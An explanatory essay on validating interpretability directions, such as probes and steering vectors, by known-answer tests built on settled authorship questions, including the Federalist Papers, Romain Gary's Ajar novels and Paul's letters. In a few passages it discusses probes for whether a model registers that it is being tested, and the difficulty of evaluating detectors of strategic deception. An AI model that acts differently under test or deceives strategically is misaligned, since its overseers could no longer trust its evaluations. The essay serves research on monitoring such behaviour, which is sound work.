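# Testing interpretability directions against the settled findings of textual scholarship

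## Directions in language models and the logic of a known-answer test

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. In language models, which produce text by predicting one piece after another, researchers often look for *directions*, patterns in a model's internal numbers that rise and fall with a concept such as sentiment, refusal or honesty. They use directions to monitor a model or to change what it writes, but they seldom have an independent record of the right answers to check whether a direction represents the concept it is named after.

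Textual scholarship is the study of who wrote a text, when, and from which sources. Nearly all specialists agree on many of these questions, and some of the agreed answers rest on manuscripts, contracts and dated printings, which are independent of language models. A researcher could test a direction against these answers by building it from texts of undisputed authorship, applying it to other such texts, and counting the mistakes. No published study seems to have done all of this with a direction that also changes a model's output, though existing work tests parts of the idea. The closest study is *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), which compares directions for mathematical concepts with the record of which definitions build on which others.

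### From activations to directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers that each layer of the model revises in turn. A token's list at a given layer is called an *activation*, usually written h. Activations in real models have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same as for activations with two entries, which can be plotted as points on a sheet of paper.

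A *direction* is a line through the space of these points. Researchers use a point's position along the line to measure how strongly a concept is present. This assumes that models store concepts along lines. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods for detecting and steering concepts, describes this "linear representation hypothesis" as an important assumption behind much of the field.

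Suppose a researcher wants a direction for the difference between George Eliot and Elizabeth Gaskell, two Victorian novelists whose major works nobody disputes. The simplest recipe is the difference of means. The researcher runs the model on passages by both, records one activation per passage, averages each novelist's activations and subtracts:

v = (mean of h over the Eliot passages) − (mean of h over the Gaskell passages)

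A simplified example uses two passages from each novelist and activations with only two entries. The Eliot passages have activations (4, 3) and (6, 1), so their mean is (5, 2). The Gaskell passages have activations (1, 2) and (3, 0), so their mean is (2, 1). Subtracting the Gaskell mean from the Eliot mean gives v = (3, 1). To score a new passage with activation h, the researcher multiplies h by v entry by entry and adds the results, which gives the dot product h·v. A passage at (4, 1) scores 4×3 + 1×1 = 13. The point halfway between the two means, (3.5, 1.5), scores 12. With 12 as the cut-off, the passage at (4, 1) is classified as Eliot's, and a passage at (3, 2), which scores 11, is classified as Gaskell's.

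A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns its direction from labelled activations instead of computing it from averages. A linear probe gives a passage the score w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is an offset, and then converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. If training produced w = (3, 1) and b = −12, the passage at (4, 1) would score 1, and the probe would give a 73% chance that Eliot wrote it. A successful probe shows that the label can be recovered from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe*, a short reference page, treats probe accuracy as an upper bound on what a model could extract along a line. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues,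 2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses.

A *steering vector* is a direction that the researcher adds to the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 0.5, the passage at (3, 2) moves to (4.5, 2.5), and its score rises from 11 to 16, well onto Eliot's side. If the model's next sentences then read more like Eliot, the direction has some effect on what the model writes. But the direction that probes a concept best need not be the one that steers it best, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports for three models.

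Unlike all of these recipes, a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a much larger set of features, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero at any one time. Each feature has its own direction. A person or another language model later names the feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the name is a guess. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check these guesses against, which is why, according to Wu and colleagues, researchers still lack a settled way to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

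### Why a direction needs checking

Subtracting one mean from another removes what the two sets of texts have in common and keeps every average difference between them, of which authorship is only one. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, list other differences common in steering research, including length, syntax, vocabulary and answer format, and warn that the resulting vector may encode these artifacts instead of the concept. Novels also differ in their editions' punctuation, their settings and their characters' names. In *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), a study of how language models handle literary style, the tokens that rank high for Eliot include Adam, Felix, Harold and Arthur, and those that rank high for Gaskell include Cynthia, Ruth and Gibson. A classifier that relies on "Adam" will do well on *Adam Bede*, but the name will not help it with *Middlemarch*.

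The two-entry example can go wrong in this way. Suppose both Eliot passages came from *Adam Bede*, whose hero is a carpenter. Suppose also that the first entry of the activation rises with talk of carpentry and only the second reflects how Eliot writes. Then v = (3, 1) is mostly a carpentry direction. It still sorts the four original passages correctly, but a Gaskell passage about a workshop, at (5, 0), scores 15 and is classified as Eliot's, while an Eliot passage with no carpenter in it, at (1, 3), scores 6 and is classified as Gaskell's.

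A *confound* is a property that varies together with the label, so that a method can succeed by detecting the property instead. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, measured a strong confound in probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. Several groups had trained such probes on test prompts that usually came from rigidly formatted benchmarks and ordinary prompts that came from real conversations, which lack that format. Devbunova trained one on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it labelled 98.8% of the benchmark prompts and none of the ordinary prompts as tests. Devbunova then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark format, and the probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests too, because it had learned to recognise features of the format such as multiple-choice questions.

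When the training texts included all four combinations of purpose and format, the share of reformatted ordinary requests that the probe misclassified as tests fell to 7.2%. The probe also identified every test prompt in casual wording, whereas the earlier probe had identified none. However, the casual test prompts were opening turns from a single dialogue dataset, so the new probe may rely on another confound, some peculiarity of that dataset.

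Getting the same direction each time doesn't help much either. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for the contrast between testing and ordinary use, putting many different wordings around identical tasks. Noël measured agreement by the cosine, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Directions from one wording, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Across four models of increasing size, changing only the wording moved the correlation between size and score from +0.94 to −0.82. A researcher who had tried only one wording would have seen near-perfect reproducibility and could have concluded that the direction belonged to the concept.

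Directions for different concepts can also be very similar. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes 1,036 concept directions built from stories. In one model, the direction for warmth against coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with the direction for empathy against indifference. Careful measurement can still distinguish the two, since for every concept the gap to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. But a researcher who tested a direction on a few warm and cold stories could hardly tell which of the two they had found. Steering may not reveal it either, since in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), vectors for rival moral theories could be substituted for one another.

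At the extreme, a confound coincides with the label in every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses truth probes with this problem and calls it perfect aliasing. No accuracy score on such data can separate the confound from the labelled property, and more data of the same kind will not help. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) illustrates the general principle with sentiment and topic. Nobody can test whether the two vary independently without seeing one change while the other stays the same. A direction built from one Eliot novel and one Gaskell novel is perfectly aliased, because "by Eliot" and "from this book" label the same passages.

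### A test with the answers already in hand

Engineers who write encryption software use known-answer tests, in which they run the program on inputs whose correct outputs are on record and compare the results. NIST, the US standards institute, has used these tests to validate implementations of ciphers. The same idea works for any method whose output someone can judge right or wrong in at least a few cases, provided that the judgments do not depend on the method.

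Concepts are harder to check than ciphers, and psychologists have more experience with them. A psychological test is meant to measure something that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or an attitude. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to support the claim that a test does this. One of its examples is a questionnaire on attitudes to the church from Thurstone and Chave's *The Measurement of Attitude* (1929). Church members and people who do not go to church should differ in their attitude to it, so a sound questionnaire should give them different scores, and this one did. Psychologists now call this known-groups validity, meaning that the measure separates groups already known to differ on the quality in question.

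Cronbach and Meehl were careful about how much this proves, since some members are lukewarm and some absentees are devout. There would be serious doubt about a questionnaire that failed to separate the groups, but one that separated them perfectly would also be suspect, because it would presumably be measuring attendance rather than attitude. They made the same point about intelligence tests, where an item that correlates 0.95 with age among schoolchildren probably does not measure intelligence.

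*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) already applies these ideas to a direction inside a language model that supposedly tracks whether outcomes are good or bad. Among other things, it requires that the reading agree across different ways of presenting the same outcome and that it not respond to features that ought to be irrelevant. A test on authorship is easier to mark than one on attitudes to the church, because the label is the fact being tested. Eliot either wrote the page or did not, whereas a church member may be lukewarm about the church. A direction could therefore separate whole novels perfectly without causing concern. If it also separated single sentences perfectly, it would probably be picking up a name, a quirk of the edition or the model's memory of the book, since many sentences in Eliot could have come from anyone.

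The researcher picks a settled distinction and divides the works on each side into two groups. The first group is used to find the direction and make every other choice, including the layer, the way of combining tokens into one activation per passage, and the cut-off. The second group, the *held-out works*, is set aside until those choices are final. The researcher then scores the held-out works, compares the scores with the settled labels, and runs the same test on some much simpler methods. *Represented but misread* (2026) shows one way to make this comparison. It tests probes for authorship information in six families of models against classifiers that use only short strings of characters, single words and word pairs, or 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. Another baseline uses the averaged token lists before any layer has processed them. If a simple method such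 as counting commas does as well as the probe, the probe's success gives no reason to think the model represents anything beyond what that method measures.

The answer key must also be reliable. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a pooled analysis of studies of human lying, estimates that unverifiable labels may inflate the reported accuracy of lie detectors by 5.7 percentage points. Scholarly labels also vary in how verifiable they are, and some are themselves based on style.

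### A verdict on the direction and a verdict on the method

Suppose the Eliot–Gaskell direction sorts the held-out novels correctly and beats the simpler methods. One conclusion is that the direction separates Eliot's prose from Gaskell's in this model, at this layer. A much more ambitious conclusion is that difference of means deserves some trust on concepts for which no answer key exists, because it found the right thing here. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish validating individual hypotheses from validating entire interpretability methods.

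Few people outside literary studies need a machine that can tell Eliot from Gaskell, so an authorship test is mainly of interest as a check on the method. The obvious use for such a check is in detecting deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may have learned a reflex, and one that lies after reading a prompt about a dishonest character may be playing a role. A prompt may even change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is honest. With labels this uncertain, researchers cannot properly score a deception detector, and a good record on authorship tests starts to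 look like an attractive substitute for direct evaluation.

Success on authorship is a reason to trust a method on deception only if we assume that it works on both concepts for the same reasons. This requires deception to leave as regular a trace in the activations as authorship does. Smith and colleagues point out that any detector can generalise only if some consistent internal mechanism accompanies the behaviour, and they give examples in which none does. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, where one piece moves aside to open another's line of attack, without containing anything that represents a discovered attack, because each one results from the search for good moves. An author's habits recur on page after page, which is some reason to expect a steady signal, but lies told for different purposes in different situations may have much less in common.

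The assumption also covers confounds. Masking characters' names may remove a confound from a comparison of novels, but it doesn't remove the role-playing cues from prompts that elicit lies. A researcher who transfers trust from one concept to the other assumes that the controls that were enough for the novels have adequate counterparts for the lies. It is hard to see how to check this without labelled examples of deception.

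There is evidence that a check that works for one kind of concept may not work for another. Researchers have often validated concept directions by steering, which means adding the direction for a concept and seeing whether the model writes more about it. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* tries this on mathematical concepts. In a model with 32 billion parameters, steering moved the internal reading the right way for 48 of 53 concepts. In a smaller related model it did so for 36, yet the concept's name appeared at most 0.01 times per hundred words, with or without steering. The direction for a mathematical concept was also almost at right angles to the direction for writing about it, which was not the case for emotions. The paper concludes that steering is at best a weak validation of directions like these.

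Two versions of a method can both be summarised as "activation steering", but a good result with one does not show that the other works. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the activations used to build the vector. On average across three models, steering succeeded 48% of the time when the vector came from the last token of a prompt that called for the behaviour, and 20% of the time when it came from an average over finished answers that displayed the behaviour.

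A verdict on the method is still possible. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the Strong Vocational Interest Blank, a questionnaire with a separate score for each occupation. Most students with high engineering scores were engineers 19 years later. Cronbach and Meehl thought this gave a little support to the scores for art and management, since all the scores rest on the theory that people will be satisfied in an occupation if they share the interests of those already happy in it. But engineering interests may settle earlier than others. If thirty scores had all predicted careers, it would be quibbling to deny the thirty-first any credit.

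### How far a pass should move anyone

A small calculation shows how much depends on the controls. Every number in it is invented. Let there be two hypotheses about the Eliot–Gaskell direction: it tracks authorship, or it tracks only vocabulary, here meaning the words that go with each novelist's subjects and characters. Before the test the two are equally probable. If the direction tracks authorship, it has a 90% chance of passing on the held-out novels. If it tracks only vocabulary, it has an 80% chance, because novelists tend to return to their subjects. By Bayes' rule, the probability of authorship after a pass is

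(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

The direction passed, but this should barely change the researcher's initial estimate of 50%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances of passing, and 90 to 80 is nearly even.

The researcher can add a control by masking the names and choosing held-out passages in which the subject points to the wrong author, such as Gaskell on carpenters. A vocabulary direction would pass this test only 10% of the time. If an authorship direction would still pass 90% of the time, the probability that a direction that passes tracks authorship is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. The direction itself is no better, and may well score lower on the harder test, but a pass is stronger evidence because a vocabulary direction would probably fail.

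The simple baselines also suggest a figure to replace the invented 80%. If a classifier that uses only word counts passes on most comparable sets of held-out works, the true figure is high. Noël ran a similar check and found that a direction built to carry no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

The calculation overstates what the control achieves because it considers only one alternative to authorship. Eliot and Gaskell are famous, so their novels were probably in the language model's training data. The model may identify the author by recognising the passage rather than its style. If authorship, vocabulary and memorisation each start with a third of the probability, and memorisation passes even the controlled test 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability of authorship from 33% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8) = 50%. Each control makes the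 explanation it was designed to test less likely, but does little to rule out the others.

Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the quality, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. For directions, the theory includes the assumption that the model has the relevant information. A small model may not represent the difference between Eliot and Gaskell at the layer in question, and then even an excellent method would fail to find it.

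A failed test is weaker evidence against a method when the model may lack the information. In an invented example, a good method passes 90% of the time if the model has the information and 10% of the time if it does not, while a bad method passes 10% of the time regardless. The researcher initially gives the method a 50% chance of being good. If the model certainly has the information, a failure cuts that probability to 10%. If there is only a 50% chance that the model has it, a good method fails half the time, and a failure cuts the probability only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. A failure is more informative if another method, such as a more flexible classifier, can recover the label from the same activations. Recovering the label from word counts is weaker support, because it shows that the signal is in the text but not that the model kept it.

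### Works are the unit, not passages

Each work should count as one independent trial, even if it yields hundreds of passages, because the passages of one novel share a narrator, a cast, a setting and an edition. If mentions of carpentry put one page of *Adam Bede* on the correct side, they will do the same for the next page. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023), which compares word frequencies between collections of texts, similarly argues that statistical tests should treat a collection as a sample of documents, not of words, because whole documents enter it at once.

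Suppose a test uses three held-out novels by Eliot and three by Gaskell, each scored by the average of its passages, and all three Eliot novels score higher than all three Gaskell novels, as predicted. If the direction had nothing to do with the author, any three of the six novels would be equally likely to carry Eliot's name. There are 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose three novels from six, and only one gives Eliot's name to the three highest-scoring novels. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this good by luck, is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, which is the lowest possible with six novels. Cutting each novel into a thousand passages makes the averages steadier but doesn't lower this minimum, because there are still only 20 ways to assign the labels.

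With four works on each side, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.014. With five, there are 252 ways, and it is about 0.004. Eliot wrote seven novels and Gaskell about six, and some of these must be used to build the direction, which limits how many are left for the test. The count of 20 holds only for works that weren't used to build the direction. If the researcher tests on the same novels that were used to build it, the direction must be rebuilt for each reassignment of labels. A small p-value rules out only luck. If the direction tracked carpentry rather than authorship, and only the three Eliot novels were full of carpenters, the test would still give a perfect split and a p-value of 0.05.

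Counting the wrong unit can change a study's conclusion. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on scoring rules for classifiers, deliberately treated 90 related pairs of results as independent, which overstated the effective sample roughly tenfold. The differences were significant at the usual threshold under this count, but not under a proper one. The gap between the two counts is even larger in interpretability experiments, because a model can generate endless text from one prompt. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating every row of data as independent would have inflated the sample more than a hundredfold.

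Noël estimated how reliably the testing-awareness score ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single wording and the usual set of test items, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Passages are roughly analogous to items, and works to wordings, so testing more passages from the same works would not make up for having too few works.

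Even whole works are too small a unit for judging the method. Six novels, or sixty, by one pair of authors test only one distinction, so a clean result on them is one success for difference of means, much as the engineering score was one success for Strong's questionnaire. Building a record like the one for the thirty occupations would require many separate distinctions, each with an answer that scholars regard as settled and enough independent works on both sides to test it.

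## Which scholarly distinctions are settled, and on what evidence

A known-answer test on texts needs reliable scholarly answers. Specialists agree almost completely about who wrote some texts but are evenly split about others, and they rely on different kinds of evidence. *External evidence* comes from outside a text's wording, for example from manuscripts, contracts, dated printings or confessions. *Internal evidence* comes from the text itself, and includes its style, its contradictions and the events it mentions. A probe uses what the model has computed from the wording, so it may respond to the same internal evidence that persuaded the scholars, but it cannot find external evidence, such as a publisher's contract, in that wording.

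### The Federalist Papers

*The Federalist* is a series of 85 essays supporting the US Constitution, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 under the shared name Publius. Shortly before his fatal duel in 1804, Hamilton left a friend a list of who wrote each essay. Madison claimed 29 essays in an 1818 edition, including some that Hamilton had claimed. According to *Hamilton & the Federalist*, an older study of the rival lists, the real controversy concerns twelve essays, numbers 49 to 58, 62 and 63.

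Most historians accept the allocation in Rudman (2012), which gives 51 essays to Hamilton, 14 to Madison and five to Jay, setting aside the twelve disputed essays and three more that most scholars regard as joint work. The evidence is external and fairly strong, since Madison had nothing to gain by leaving 51 essays to a political rival. Some attributions also have independent support. Rakove and Sheehan, in *The Cambridge Companion to The Federalist*, describe a debate of June 1789 in which a congressman quoted No. 77. Hamilton's friend Egbert Benson told the House that Publius had since changed his mind, and the congressman wrote privately that the author was hoping to run the new government's finances. This fits Hamilton, who became Treasury secretary that September. An author's own list can still contain mistakes. Hamilton credited Jay with No. 54, but Jay had written No. 64 instead.

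The historian Douglass Adair argued in 1944 that Madison wrote all twelve disputed essays. He could not settle numbers 52 to 58 from their content, so he relied on evidence such as where each man was at the time. Rakove and Sheehan report that nearly every scholar since then has agreed, and Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's statistics on word frequencies supported the same conclusion in 1964. Rudman, however, argues that many of the twelve, and perhaps all, are collaborations, and Smyth (1978), in the dissertation *The Federalist*, gave at least one to Hamilton, four to Madison and six to both men. The undisputed essays are a better test for a direction, because word counts now form part of the case for Madison and a direction that agrees with the majority on the disputed essays may reflect only those counts.

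However, twelve of Madison's 14 form one unbroken run, numbers 37 to 48, so they are less independent than twelve separate works. Subject is also a confound, because Madison wrote mostly about the legislature and the separation of powers while Hamilton covered the executive and the courts. Madison corrected and polished his essays for the 1818 edition, according to the Library of Congress's *The Founders’ Footnotes*, so that edition mixes his prose from two periods thirty years apart. The original newspaper texts avoid this problem.

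### Romain Gary and Émile Ajar

The French novelist Romain Gary published four books in the 1970s as Émile Ajar. Bellos explains in *Romain Gary* that Gary was tired of being a celebrity and wanted people to read him for what he could write. A businessman delivered the first manuscript in an envelope with a Brazilian stamp, and the contract had forged signatures.

The second Ajar novel, *La Vie devant soi*, won the Prix Goncourt in 1975. No author may win it twice, and Gary had already won in 1956. His relative Paul Pavlowitch was playing Ajar in public, and when journalists discovered the family connection, they asked Gary whether he had written the books. Gary denied it and then wrote *Pseudo* (1976), a mock confession with Pavlowitch as its narrator. According to the translator's introduction at PEN America, nobody afterwards dared to suggest that Gary was Ajar.

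The literary world credited the books to the wrong author for about five years. Gary died in December 1980, and the truth came out in July 1981, according to Akadem's *Affaire Ajar 2*. Pavlowitch admitted that he had not written the books, and Gary's own account of the hoax appeared. Gary's son, former wife, typist and lawyers had known all along. A few people claimed for years afterwards that they had met the real Ajar, but there is no serious doubt today that Gary wrote the books.

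The case is useful because one author wrote in two styles. Gary deliberately altered his French in the first Ajar novel, adding words from the other languages he knew. Tirvengadum, in *Linguistic Fingerprints and Literary Fraud*, found that the word frequencies of *La Vie devant soi* differ from those of Gary's earlier novels. A direction that follows surface style would therefore tend to separate Ajar from Gary, which would be a mistake about authorship, since Gary confessed to being Ajar. Because the case supplies only one author, a researcher would also need texts by other French novelists of the period, to check that a direction that groups Ajar with Gary doesn't group everyone with Gary.

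### The letters of Paul

Thirteen letters in the New Testament name the apostle Paul as their author. An older tradition also credited Paul with the Letter to the Hebrews, which names no author. Foster (2012), in *Who Wrote 2 Thessalonians?*, reports an informal survey of about 109 scholars at a British conference in September 2011. The respondents were the audience for a paper in which Foster defended Paul's authorship of one of the disputed letters.

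| Letter | Paul wrote it | Paul did not | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romans, 1 Corinthians, 2 Corinthians, Galatians, 1 Thessalonians | 109 for each | 0 | 0 |
| Philippians | 108 | 1 | 0 |
| Philemon | 108 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 Thessalonians | 63 | 13 | 35 |
| Colossians | 56 | 17 | 36 |
| Ephesians | 39 | 42 | 28 |
| 2 Timothy | 26 | 58 | 24 |
| Titus | 25 | 62 | 21 |
| 1 Timothy | 23 | 59 | 25 |
| Hebrews | 0 | 100 | 9 |

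Paul's authorship of the first seven letters looks as settled as anything in ancient literature, but the evidence is almost entirely internal. The letters share a voice and a set of arguments, and they deal with awkward local quarrels that a later forger would have had little reason to invent. *Computational Stylometrics and the Pauline Corpus* (2025) objects that nobody can independently verify any of them. The earliest surviving reference to Paul's letters is probably in 1 Clement, a Christian letter written decades after his death. A few scholars reject all seven. Livesey, in *The Letters of Paul in their Roman Literary Context* (2024), attributes them to the mid-second-century school of Marcion, a Christian teacher in Rome. The Dutch Radicals, a group of nineteenth-century critics, also dated them to the second century.

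Critics who doubt that Paul wrote 2 Thessalonians point first to its timetable for the return of Christ, which seems to conflict with the expectation in 1 Thessalonians that Christ could return at any moment. They add that it follows the structure of the earlier letter too closely yet differs from it in style. Foster replies that Paul could have adjusted his teaching when the first letter had the wrong effect, and that scholars have no agreed measure of how much stylistic difference implies a second author. Colossians and Ephesians have unusually long sentences and a grander picture of the church than the undisputed letters, and Ephesians repeats much of Colossians. Defenders of Paul's authorship attribute the differences to new circumstances or a secretary.

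Most scholars think Paul did not write the Pastorals, the two letters to Timothy and one to Titus. *Paul's Style and the Problem of the Pastoral Letters* (Pracht and McCauley, 2025) sets out the main arguments. The Pastorals assume a more organised church, with defined offices, and show less urgency about the end of the world. They tend to use "faith" to mean a body of teaching, while Paul usually means a religious attitude. They also restrict the role of women more than the undisputed letters do. Hebrews is the clearest case of a text Paul did not write. Its Greek and theology are unlike his, and Origen, a third-century Christian scholar, remarked on the difference in language.

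Textbooks can give a misleading picture of what specialists believe. Foster found several scholars who state the consensus that Paul wrote seven letters and then depart from it. James Dunn accepted 2 Thessalonians as Paul's and thought that Timothy had probably written Colossians while Paul was alive. Timothy Gombis accepted all thirteen letters attributed to Paul. A researcher who treated the usual seven as all that Paul wrote would be relying on a consensus that many of the scholars who report it do not share.

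In November 2024, Bruce Longenecker and Zen Hess surveyed 153 members of the Society of Biblical Literature at its meeting in San Diego. About 65% thought that Paul was at least somewhat involved in writing Ephesians and 29% that he was not, according to The Sacred Page's *The 2024 Survey of Pauline Scholars* (2024). In 2011, only 36% had said that Paul wrote it. But the two surveys asked different questions, and a scholar who thinks a colleague wrote Ephesians on Paul's instructions could answer "no" to the 2011 question and "somewhat" to the 2024 one. *The 2024 Survey of Pauline Scholars* suggests that the pool of respondents, rather than a great shift in opinion, may explain the difference. Patheos' *Which Letters of Paul did Paul Really Write?* adds that many respondents were probably American, and that Europeans would generally be more sceptical.

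The newer question suits a test on style better, because Paul did not produce his letters alone. A man named Tertius greets the readers of Romans as its writer, and several other letters name co-senders. Even a correct label of "Paul" may therefore cover the wording of more than one person.

### Dating: Isaiah 40–55 and the Donation of Constantine

The prophet Isaiah lived in Jerusalem in the eighth century BCE. Chapters 40 to 55 of the book of Isaiah address Judeans in exile in Babylon about 150 years later, and name the Persian king Cyrus, who captured Babylon in 539 BCE. Until the end of the eighteenth century, almost everyone believed Isaiah had foreseen these events, according to *The Date of Isaiah XL.-LXVI*, a chapter from a nineteenth-century commentary. Most scholars now attribute the chapters to a later writer or writers, called Second Isaiah or Deutero-Isaiah. Rational Faiths'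 *The Prophet Isaiah* reports that many evangelical scholars now hold this view too.

The prophet's appeal to Cyrus's first successes as something the audience can already check is stronger evidence than Cyrus's name, which a later scribe could have inserted. Scriptural Mormonism's *What Do the References to Cyrus Imply?* (2023) reproduces a passage in which the biblical scholar Gary V. Smith identifies this appeal as the central issue for two leading commentators, Brevard Childs and Hugh Williamson. Smith disagrees with them. In *Cyrus or Sennacherib?* (2015), he finds the evidence for an audience in Babylon inconclusive and argues for a setting in Judah before the exile, which is a minority position.

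The majority's evidence is internal, but it depends on a career that historians can date from Babylonian and Persian records, so the argument doesn't require a judgment about style. The evidence establishes the century of the chapters more securely than the year. Many commentators place them shortly before the fall of Babylon, while *HIST 1100*, a set of university course notes (Damen, 2022), places them after the exiles' return.

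Scholars are less sure that there was one Second Isaiah. In *Do We Still Need Deutero-Isaiah?*, Coggins (1998) writes that the hypothesis had become one of the field's "assured results", but he doubts that the term is still useful. Berges, in *The Book of Isaiah as Isaiah's Book*, proposes a group of temple singers instead of a single anonymous prophet. A test could therefore rely on the date of these chapters but should not treat them as the work of a known individual. Chapters 1 to 39 need equal care as comparison texts, because scholars also assign parts of them to later writers.

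The *Donation of Constantine*, a simpler case, is a document in which the fourth-century emperor supposedly grants the pope authority over the western half of the Roman empire. The Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla exposed it as a forgery in 1440. He pointed out that it lists "satraps", Persian governors, among Rome's officials and treats Constantinople as an established centre of the church before the city had that name or role. He also ridiculed its Latin as the language of a later age. There was external evidence too, since no historian of Constantine's time mentions so large a gift and there is no sign that any pope took possession of it. The oldest surviving manuscript is from the ninth century.

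Nobody now defends the Donation of Constantine as genuine, although historians still debate whether it was forged in the eighth century or the ninth. Even without Valla's remarks on style, the other evidence would be enough to show that it is a forgery. Its weakness as a test is that one short document provides only one trial.

### Composition: the Pentateuch and the Gospels

The Pentateuch, the first five books of the Bible, tells several stories twice. Genesis has two accounts of creation, and in the flood story Noah takes one pair of every animal in some verses and seven pairs of the clean ones in others. Nineteenth-century scholars concluded that an editor had combined four documents, which they labelled J (the Yahwist, after its name for God, Yahweh), E (the Elohist), D (the source of Deuteronomy) and P (the Priestly source). Julius Wellhausen gave the theory its classic form, which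 dated J to the tenth century BCE, E to the ninth, D to the seventh and P last, after the exile. For most of the twentieth century nearly all specialists accepted some version of the theory.

In the 1970s scholars began to dispute that agreement. John Van Seters and Hans Heinrich Schmid argued that J dated from around the time of the exile, about four centuries later than the classical date. Van Seters also reduced E to two short passages at most. Rolf Rendtorff's work led others to see the Pentateuch as a collection of shorter narratives that editors joined in stages. These critics agreed more about the faults of the old theory than about what should replace it. Some scholars, especially in North America and Israel, still defend the four documents, but they separate the sources by following the plot and give less weight to style.

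Most scholars still accept that some form of the Priestly source (P) existed, though they disagree about where it ends, and many call the remaining material "non-Priestly". They recognise P by its interest in ritual and genealogy and by recurring formulas such as "these are the generations of". The contradictions in the flood story are evidence independent of style, but scholars also use the formulas to decide which verses belong to P, and no separate copy of P survives to check those decisions against. A researcher who built a test on separating J from E in 1960 could have cited almost universal agreement, but the test's labels would be contested today.

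The scholarly view of how the first three Gospels are related has proved more stable. Matthew, Mark and Luke tell many of the same stories in the same order, often in the same Greek words, so some of the writers must have copied. Most scholars hold that Mark came first and that Matthew and Luke both used it. About nine-tenths of Mark's content has a parallel in Matthew, but Mark is unlikely to be an abridgement of Matthew, because it lacks the birth of Jesus and the Sermon on the Mount yet tells many of the shared stories at greater length.

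Small differences in wording also suggest that Matthew used Mark. Mark writes that Jesus could do no mighty work in his home town, while Matthew writes that he did not do many there. A writer seems more likely to have softened Mark's statement than to have sharpened Matthew's. Matthew also introduces Herod by his correct title, tetrarch, but a few verses later calls him king, as Mark does. Matthew seems to have slipped back into the wording of his source.

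Early Christian writers generally said that Matthew was written first, so external testimony is against Mark's priority. A minority of modern scholars still puts Matthew first, and many of them think Mark drew on both Matthew and Luke. Scholars disagree much more about the material that Matthew and Luke share but Mark lacks. Some attribute it to a lost source, known as Q, while others think Luke copied it from Matthew. A test of copying could therefore rely on Mark's priority with some confidence, but not on any claim about which way material passed between Matthew and Luke.

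### When the scholars relied on style

Style was part of the case against Paul's authorship of the Pastorals from the beginning. Pracht and McCauley describe how Friedrich Schleiermacher questioned whether Paul wrote 1 Timothy in 1807, largely because so many of its words appear nowhere else. Later in the century, Heinrich Holtzmann listed 25 particles (small connecting words) that are typical of Paul but missing from the Pastorals.

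Suppose a researcher builds a direction from Paul's undisputed letters and finds that it separates them from the Pastorals, as most specialists do. If the direction responds to connecting words, using this match as confirmation would be circular, because the specialists' conclusion would come from the same words. The two results would match whether or not Paul wrote the Pastorals.

Circularity can also make the worse of two directions score higher on a test. One person might write seven letters in a plain style and then, late in life, three in an elaborate style. Scholars who judge by style would assign the three late letters to an imitator. A direction that tracks only style would match their attributions for all ten letters and score 100%. A direction that tracks the author despite the change of style would correctly group all ten together but score only 70%.

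Something close to this could have happened with Ajar. An answer key from 1978 would have listed Gary and Ajar as different people, and a direction that separated them by style would have passed. After Gary's confession, the same direction would have failed, although the novels had not changed. If Gary and everyone else who knew the secret had kept it, reference books could still list them as two people.

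Bible Odyssey's *Paul and Authorship* compares judging whether Paul wrote a letter to attributing a painting to Rembrandt, where experts combine the differences they observe with judgment that comes from experience. The comparison is fair, but a museum can also test the paint and canvas in a laboratory. Scholars can't run an equivalent test on Paul's letters because the originals are lost.

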